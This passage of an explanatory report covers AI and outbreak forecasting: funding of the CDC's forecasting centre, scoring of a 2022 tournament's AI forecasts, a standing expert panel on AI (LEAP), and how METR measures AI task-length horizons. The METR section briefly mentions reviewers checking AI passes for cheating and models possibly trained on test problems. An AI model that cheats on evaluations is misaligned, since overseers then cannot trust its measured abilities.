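CFA started with $200 million, but it has never had secure funding or much independence. The January 2021 presidential memorandum that led to its creation called for a plan for an interagency national centre, according to the White House's *Summit on Strengthening the Nation’s Early Warning System for Health Threats* (2022). CFA instead became part of the CDC and reported to its director. It also grew slowly, and had filled 59% of its posts by the end of 2023.

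On 10 October 2025, during the government shutdown, about 1,300 CDC employees received layoff notices. The agency withdrew about 700 of them the next day, according to *When Public Health Is Torn Apart* (Crosier, 2025), which lists CFA among the centres that lost staff. In a column for WhoWhatWhy, the virologist Angela Rasmussen wrote that the cuts had removed the staff of CFA's "Inform" division, who explain the centre's findings to officials and the public. On 15 October a federal judge temporarily blocked the layoffs.

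The division survived in some form. On 19 December, Rebecca Kahn, speaking as a member of the division, presented the CDC's updated season outlook to state and local health departments. Her presentation does not show how many of her colleagues had kept their jobs.

The administration's 2027 budget proposal would merge CFA and another data programme into the CDC's data modernisation work. The combined effort would receive $280 million, an increase of $65 million (NACCHO, 2026). Forecasting might get none of the increase, and without a separate budget for CFA it would be easier to move money from forecasts to data systems. In March 2026, dozens of health organisations had written to Congress asking for $495 million for the same three activities, including $100 million specifically for CFA (NEHA, 2026).

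According to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, Congress had largely rejected similar restructuring and cuts in its 2026 budget, passed on 3 February after a second lapse in funding. The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill by 34 votes to 28 on 9 June. The bill does not follow the administration's plan to restructure the health department, according to NACCHO's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026). This is a good sign for CFA but does not settle its budget. That month the social science association COSSA thought the financial year would almost certainly begin in October under a continuing resolution, a temporary measure that usually keeps spending near its existing level.

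### What outside teams could keep going

The disruption of autumn 2025 tested how much outbreak forecasting depended on the government. The CDC missed the October update to its season outlook, while Metaculus's monthly forecasts continued. FluSight started late, but dozens of outside teams were ready to submit forecasts, and it could have run without CFA's model.

Open code protects some of the work in the same way. CFA's policy is to share as much of its analysis as possible, and anyone can download the Chicago measles model and adapt it to another shelter. Delphi also runs an open-source archive of public health data that keeps earlier versions of the figures, so modellers can still see what the data looked like on a given day.

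When the government stopped releasing emergency department data during the shutdown, outside teams had no current data to work from and could not replace it themselves. Many of them also rely on federal money. Insight Net's 13 main partners receive their awards through CFA, so if the centre closed, a university could keep its code but might be unable to pay the people who run it.

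## The 2022 tournament forecasts of AI progress, scored in 2025

Anyone who keeps the original forecasts can grade predictions about AI the same way as predictions about flu. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, graded forecasts from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 people estimated the risks to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other threats. They also answered shorter-term questions, including several about AI progress, which turned out to be much faster than they expected.

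### How the tournament worked

The tournament brought together experts on these threats and superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These numbers are probably swapped, since the same write-up lists 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk.

FRI had good reason to include superforecasters. They had proved themselves in the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the project's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts and beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. But the tournament's questions were about events such as changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe, and Hadshar notes that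 there is limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates.

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in an interview that the team spent about six months on definitions for its questions (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to human extinction, so nobody could compare them.

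Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts. FRI later merged the groups so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other before forecasting again, as Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. FRI also gave prizes for good written explanations, to encourage participants to share their best arguments.

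*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. Some participants blamed the format in their comments on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it arrived. Another commenter cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

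FRI couldn't wait until 2050 or 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other participants would forecast and the closest guesses scored best. Superforecasters outscored the experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' views. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

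The later results are a reason for governments not to use reciprocal scoring for AI, even though it gives scores immediately. Superforecasters had the better reciprocal scores, but their forecasts of AI progress were further from the truth.

### The AI results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Three of them concerned benchmarks, standard tests for AI systems: MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

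FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These percentages are better than they look. Participants gave a range of possible scores for each benchmark, and the table presumably shows the probability they assigned to a score at least as high as the actual one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 50%, because half the outcomes should fall in the upper half of the forecast range. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY is therefore close to ideal, and their figures for MATH and MMLU are low but unremarkable.

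The superforecasters' figures are harder to excuse. For a calibrated group, results given a 7.2% chance would happen about one time in 14, and results given a 2.3% chance about one time in 43. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the superforecasters' median forecast for the gold medal was 2035, ten years too late. The experts' median was 2030.

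Problems with the forecasts were apparent by 2023. Jacob Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) examined participants' forecasts for 2024. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH was 55%, meaning they saw only a one-in-twenty chance of a higher score. But in July 2022, about when those forecasts were due, Google's Minerva model had raised the record from 7% to 50%. The superforecasters had apparently missed this result, and the experts may have done better simply because they had seen the news. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%.

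Superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts in later stages, but not by enough. At least one participant had taken the results of an earlier forecasting project, which Steinhardt had commissioned, as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". That project's forecast for MATH in mid-2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%.

Even a benchmark score can be hard to settle. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. One reader of Steinhardt's post thought this might count towards a similar question on Metaculus. Another replied that a comment in early 2022 had ruled out calculators, but conceded the question itself might not mention the restriction. So the next score on MATH could depend on a rule that some forecasters had never seen.

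### Equally accurate overall

The experts' lead on AI did not hold across all 38 questions that FRI scored. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

One reason the experts did not come out ahead is that they overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

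On these questions the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this time it made their forecasts less accurate. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology. An agency that gave AI experts more weight because of the four AI questions might be rewarding that optimism along with their knowledge.

Neither group's members beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. A no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply. The average over all 38 questions is therefore a poor guide to which method suits AI forecasting.

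### Why averaging could not rescue the forecasts

Combining forecasts greatly improved accuracy across the tournament as a whole, with the median forecast about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But the median still did not beat the rule that continued the trend, and on AI nearly all forecasters had erred in the same direction.

With squared error, there is an exact formula for how much averaging helps:

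error of the average = mean error of the individuals − spread of their forecasts

The spread here is the mean squared distance between each forecast and the average. Suppose one person gives an event a 5% chance, another gives it a 25% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.95² = 0.9025 and 0.75² = 0.5625, with a mean of 0.7325. The average forecast of 15% scores 0.85² = 0.7225. This is better than the mean score by 0.01, which equals the spread, since each forecast is 0.1 from the average and 0.1² = 0.01.

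Averaging helps much more when people disagree widely. If the two forecasts had been 5% and 95%, the individual scores would have averaged 0.4525, but the combined forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Averaging the Olympiad forecasts would have helped little because they were so close together. The superforecasters' 2.3% has a Brier score of about 0.955, and the experts' 8.6% about 0.835. The average of the two forecasts, 5.45%, scores 0.894, which is only 0.001 better than the mean of the two scores and worse than the experts' score alone. No weighted average could have exceeded the experts' 8.6%. Some methods of combining forecasts push the result further from 50%, on the theory that each person has only part of the evidence, but here they would have pushed it closer to zero.

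The same limit applies to forecasts of quantities. If a benchmark score turns out to be 85 and two people predicted 75 and 95, their average is exactly right. If they predicted 60 and 70, their average is 65, and even a weighted average can't exceed 70. The CDC's flu ensemble fails at turning points for the same reason.

The participants' written reasons show how they came to share an error. They forecast the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, reports median forecasts of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts of all kinds. The superforecasters' median was lower than the $60 million that the research group Epoch estimated for 2023.

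Several teams thought that spending had levelled off. They cited cutbacks at Meta and Google, a shortage of text for training, and cheaper computing that would make large budgets unnecessary. Some forecasters wondered whether the recent spending was just researchers "showing off". Others, however, pointed to competition between wealthy companies. Most of the arguments for low spending were reasonable, but they relied on the same public evidence, so agreement among several teams did not make them much more reliable.

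Discussion can make this problem worse by bringing forecasts closer together without improving them. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, exists. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates fell by 42% during the tournament. The benefit of averaging forecasts is proportional to the square of their standard deviation, so it fell by about two-thirds. The discussion was still worthwhile if it also made individual forecasts more accurate, but nobody will know for years. The AI experts' estimates moved further apart, though only five experts answered the question.

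Better information would have helped more than another way of averaging the forecasts. One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's post, recalled declining to answer the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result "many months before the public". Other commenters argued about whether people who know company secrets should be free to use them in forecasts. Declining was honourable, but it meant that someone who knew part of the answer contributed nothing to the combined forecast. Flu forecasters have less of this problem because the CDC releases its hospital counts to every team at once.

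### How much four questions can prove

Four AI questions are a small sample, and their outcomes were closely connected. If they had been independent, the chance of four results at least as surprising as these would have been about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 under the experts'. But one good model can raise scores on several tests. In June 2023 GPT-4 held the MMLU record, and a version of it with extra training in mathematics held the MATH record. A forecaster who underestimated GPT-4 would have been wrong about both, so the four misses may amount to little more than one or two independent mistakes.

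Different forecasters in Steinhardt's earlier project also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in its first year, which makes it less likely that the tournament's misses were just bad luck. In the second year, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did well. This suggests that people can learn from such mistakes, although two benchmarks in one year are a small test.

The participants also could not update their forecasts after 31 October 2022, when FRI froze them, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Olympiad forecast was therefore almost three years old when AI reached the gold standard, whereas a CDC flu forecast is out of date after a week. The superforecasters had given the 2024 record on MMLU only a 5% chance of passing a certain level. By August 2023, Metaculus forecasters, who could still update, put that chance at 50%.

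The freeze is therefore a good reason not to judge a regular forecasting service by these results, but it is a weaker defence of the forecasts themselves. An official who used them in autumn 2022 to plan for the next three years could not have waited for updates, and would have prepared for slower AI progress than occurred.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with separate accuracy records for different kinds of forecasters. This would produce scores sooner and show whether the experts' lead on AI lasts. That lead may not last, because superforecasters are no longer always the more cautious group. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years before the date experts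 gave.

Scores on near-term questions may still be of little use in judging who is right on the largest ones. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. An agency could therefore use forecasters' records of predicting benchmark results to choose whom to trust about next year's models, but it couldn't use them to settle the disagreement about extinction.

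The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and AI experts put it at 9%.

Some faults in forecasts are visible before the outcomes are known. In a survey after the tournament, the median expert gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 10% chance of this by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 3.8% and 3%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 cannot be lower. The 2070 question called this level of growth "transformative AI" and the 2100 question did not, which may have led people to think about the two questions differently. An agency could check for contradictions like these when the forecasts arrive and ask the forecasters to resolve them before it publishes anything.

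## A standing expert panel on AI: the LEAP surveys

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI's next large project after the 2022 tournament, sends forecasters a new survey about once a month. The surveys began in June 2025, and FRI published the first results on 10 November. FRI plans to continue the surveys for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public completed at least one of the first three surveys.

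### How the panel works

FRI looked for experts whom officials would probably consult about AI. The panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Experts who answer every survey earn $2,000 a year, and FRI also awards prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions. Superforecasters get half the pay, and the median superforecaster spends twice as long on each survey.

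Experts who agree to join the panel may think differently from those who decline. About 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people who work on risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. When FRI gave the underrepresented groups more weight, the results hardly changed.

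Panellists see background material, past figures and the rules for settling each question. For example, LEAP asks how well AI will do on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that usually take experts hours or days. The score reported by Epoch, the research group behind the test, normally settles the question. If Epoch changes the problems, FRI will try to have models tested on the original ones. If a model was trained on the problems, FRI may adjust its score or discard it. Some other questions may lack reliable data. FRI will then ask the panel to estimate the current value on the resolution date, so the same people would supply both the forecast and the outcome.

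Even carefully written questions can have flaws. FRI dropped one about AI tutoring in schools because panellists had read it in opposite ways. Another question, on the share of US working hours that generative AI would assist, gave the current figure as 2%. A revised version of the underlying study later put it at about 4%, so anyone who had built a forecast on the 2% figure had started too low.

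FRI uses the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. For quantities, panellists usually give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, and FRI scores each one separately. For the 75th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point the outcome is above it, or 0.25 for each point below. The CDC's weighted interval score is twice the average of such penalties over all of a forecast's quantiles, so LEAP and FluSight score quantities in essentially the same way. But LEAP collects only three quantiles, compared with FluSight's 23, so its forecasts can't be used to check whether the panel gives extreme outcomes the right probability, which is what the flu ensemble has done worst at.

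FRI usually combines the experts' answers by taking medians, as the CDC does for flu. The median expert expected AI to assist 18% of US working hours in 2030, and the medians of the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. FRI also averages the experts' full probability distributions, which widens that range to between 7.3% and 34.6%. Averaging the distributions keeps the disagreement between experts, which an official would not see from the 18% alone. That disagreement accounted, on average, for about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts.

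### The Millennium Prize forecast

In the second survey, in August and September 2025, FRI asked the experts whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics." The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, only one of which had been solved. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

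Sceptics argued that the problems needed conceptual breakthroughs that current language models could not make. One cited the Clay institute's president, who had said that June that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Optimists noted that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said his company was close to solving one of the problems. Many of them also thought that modestly better language models would be enough if they worked with mathematicians and proof-checking software.

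The optimists were right. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for how fluids move, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

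About a year after the survey, AI had done what the question described in the ordinary sense of the words, but LEAP's rules are stricter. They require credible reports from the Clay institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial AI help. In the second case, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

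Alpöge has given the testimony in a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), where he wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he also credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The specialists would have to decide whether that was enough. They would not need to vote on the Navier–Stokes proof if the institute accepted that AI had found it. Scientific American mentions rumours among mathematicians about where the proof came from, and OpenAI's denial of them.

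In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, explains that the institute considers a problem solved only if a qualifying outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Mayland therefore gave the 2027 deadline only a 2% chance, but he put 2030 at 40% and 2040 at 80%.

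On his reading, neither proof can count by the end of 2027. Either could count by the end of 2030 if a qualifying outlet publishes it by the end of 2028 and the institute then acts quickly. But the institute took more than seven years after publication to recognise the one earlier solution, and a similar delay would push these proofs past the deadline. LEAP's own rules don't mention the prize or a waiting period, so a plain statement from the institute that a solution exists might be enough, though FRI would have to decide.

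That decision will greatly affect the scores. If the 2030 question resolves "yes", the experts' 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64 and Mayland's 40% gets 0.36. If it resolves "no" because the institute is slow, the experts get 0.04 and Mayland gets 0.16, so the experts would score better even though AI had solved two of the problems.

The 20% is therefore hard to interpret as a forecast of AI's abilities. Many forecasters who gave low probabilities cited the waiting period, and said it made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible whatever AI could do. The published median doesn't separate doubts about the institute from doubts about AI. The survey could have separated them by asking when AI would produce a proof that passed a computer check, and then asking when the institute would recognise it.

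### Coding and task length

A forecast in the fourth survey proved too low much sooner. In November and December 2025, LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

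A reader's comment on that post gives a reason for caution. The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the survey, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the jump, since a model that solved 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 only about one time in 20. But a difference of only two or three problems separated an accurate forecast from a bad one.

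The eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. Some panellists may have answered after seeing the result, because the survey stayed open for three more days.

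These results and the mathematical proofs suggest that the panel expects AI to improve too slowly. The 2022 tournament's benchmark forecasts erred in the same direction. However, early results can reveal only this kind of mistake. If experts expect AI to reach a milestone by 2030, reaching it in 2026 would show that they were too cautious, but nobody can show that they were too bold until 2030 has passed. The median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from about 0.27% in late 2024. Mayland's forecast was 2.2%. If the experts' forecast is too high, FRI will find out only from the full-year data.

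FRI does not yet seem to have published an accuracy report for the whole panel. It has discussed individual results when announcing new surveys, but surprises are more likely to get attention there than forecasts that turned out about right.

### How the panel's expectations moved

LEAP can also show how the same people change their minds. In the first question it repeated, panellists compared AI's expected effect on society by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. The scale put credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium"). The highest level, 10, was for changes comparable to the rise of humans.

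The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first survey and the eighth, about nine months later:

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and nearly caught up with them. But most people changed little, and 11% lowered their forecasts by more than one level. Across all the experts who answered, the chance of level 9 or higher rose only from 32% to 35%. Nobody will be able to score these forecasts, because FRI decided at the start that the question was too subjective to resolve.

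The eighth survey also asked about AGI, which FRI defined as a commercial AI system that could outperform a highly skilled professional at nearly all economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median forecast for the year this would happen was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

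Each of these dates assumes that AGI arrives this century. If the experts see an 80% chance that it does, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, their overall chance for 2050 is about 40%, and it would pass 50% only some years later. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people. FRI will have to repeat the question before anyone can tell whether the dates have moved.

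### Disputes over FRI's summaries

FRI has sometimes misread LEAP's questions in its reports. In the first survey, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description as the best match when FRI surveys them that December. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

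A share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that most panellists will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance. An official can't tell from the answer alone which the experts meant.

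Readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, and FRI changed the wording in its report and announcement. Under the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate, but much less useful to someone who wants to know how likely rapid progress is.

The paper also needed a better summary of the "slow" scenario, which it described as progress levelling off close to 2025 abilities. In the survey, the scenario included AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less progress still had to pick "slow" as the closest match, so the 28% that experts gave it does not measure how many of them thought AI would stall.

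The other dispute concerned the fifth survey, published on 23 February 2026. Respondents forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of how well AI systems predict events. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In its summary, FRI called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the summary left out the full report's caveats. Many who expected an early AI win also thought it would mean little. The superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024, while AI systems were answering different ones, with scores statistically adjusted for difficulty. Many questions were about weather, sport or financial data, where access to data helps more than judgement. FRI also tests many AI systems,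 so one might eventually win by luck.

Good Judgment has an interest in superforecasters' reputation, since it sells their predictions and LEAP recruits its superforecasters through the company. Its complaint about the missing caveats is still fair. The word "bullish" is easier to defend, since superforecasters did give the earliest date, and later results suggest that even their date was too cautious. Later in 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found the leading systems about as accurate as the superforecasters, though not clearly better. FRI also announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for that autumn, which would address the complaint about old answers but not the one about the choice of questions.

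### LEAP compared with a forecast hub

LEAP shares FluSight's written rules and proper scores, but works differently in other respects:

| | FluSight | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a question | Every week in season | About once a year, for recurring questions |
| Simple rule to beat | Last week's number, scored with the models | Past figures, shown to panellists as background |
| Use of scores | Public evaluation after each season | Prizes for panellists |
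| Run by | A government agency | A research institute with private funding |

The monthly schedule makes LEAP look more up to date than it is. FRI uses most months to ask about new subjects, such as robotics or national security, so an official who wants the panel's current view on one subject may have to rely on an answer that is nearly a year old. The coding forecast was out of date within weeks. FRI could repeat two or three core questions in each monthly survey, but it would then have to ask about fewer subjects.

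Anyone can look up the forecasts for every question in an online explorer, and FRI publishes its resolution rules and the panel's main arguments. To check the scoring as Bracher did for FluSight, outsiders would also need each panellist's answers and the full method. By November 2025, Murphy and colleagues had chosen the scoring rules but left the details of adjusting for difficult questions to later updates. They also keep the criteria for judging written explanations secret so that panellists cannot write to please the judges.

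LEAP shows its panellists useful past figures, but this doesn't test whether their forecasts are more accurate than simple rules based on those figures. FRI could test that by scoring the panel against the no-change and trend rules it used for the 2022 tournament. If the trend rule were more accurate on AI benchmarks, an official would do better to use it.

FRI designed LEAP for policymakers, but no government agency sets its questions. The questions come from research papers, prediction sites, the writings of AI leaders, FRI's advisers and the panellists themselves. Officials can suggest a question through the same online form as anyone else. The CDC, by contrast, can add a question when it needs an answer, as it did in 2025 with flu's share of emergency department visits.

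## Trend forecasts of AI task length and their quarterly updates

An official would probably use METR's time horizon, the best-known regular measurement of what AI systems can do, to test the LEAP panel against a simple trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which expresses AI ability in human working time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Forecasters have since extended METR's trend line to predict when AI could replace software engineers.

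### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task completed in 2 hours by one person and 8 hours by another counts as a 4-hour task. It often uses an expert's estimate for the other tasks. Each AI model then attempts every task several times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.

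METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 4 hours and β is 1. The model then has a 50% chance of completing a 4-hour task, an 80% chance for a 1-hour task and a 20% chance for a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the measure in LEAP's question, is therefore 1 hour.

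A 4-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon cannot necessarily do half of an engineer's job. METR's contractors start without background knowledge, so their times resemble those of a new hire, and the tasks come with clear instructions and automatic marking. Performance also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed another third.

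### Fitting the trend

Horizons have grown from minutes to hours, so METR plots them on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance. In log2 hours, 1 hour is 0, 2 hours is 1, 16 hours is 4 and 64 hours is 6. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. METR first estimated the doubling time in March 2025, at about seven months.

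In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measurement. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and also moved to different testing software, which made little difference. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but contractors had timed only five of them. The doubling time depends on both the version and the period:

| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
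|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks made older models look weaker and newer ones stronger. The estimated task length for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. The trend since 2023 became steeper largely because METR had changed the test. METR considered the new set better, but acknowledged that it had chosen the tasks without rigid criteria and was now measuring something slightly different.

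The choice of period matters even more for a forecast. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow in ten months to about 35 hours with a doubling time of 197 days, 60 hours with 131 days and 130 hours with 89 days. An official could get any of these forecasts from METR's data by choosing when the trend begins.

Equal distances on the chart may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differed little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may have come from models moving through that easier range. This can't explain all of the growth, because the horizon also rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet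 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year later.

### Measuring models near the top of the range

The 95% interval for the time horizon of Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR's David Rein, quoted by Understanding AI, warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

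The main problem was a shortage of tasks that the model could not do. None lasted more than 30 hours, so there was little evidence of where its success rate fell below half. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the model's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks in one collection. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

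Better performance can also shorten the horizon estimated from the fitted curve. When METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real results included occasional failures on very easy tasks, which made the curve slope gently. Removing those failures made it steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

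Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people add more doubt. METR found that four-fifths of its estimates were probably within a factor of four of the truth. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, and correcting for this might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. These changes moved the doubling time by less than 10%. METR's data therefore seem better suited to measuring the speed of progress than the ability of a particular model.

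On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected an error in its software that had made the curves too shallow and so inflated recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered some of these horizons by 20%. A forecast question that does not specify which version of the results to use could resolve differently before and after such a correction.

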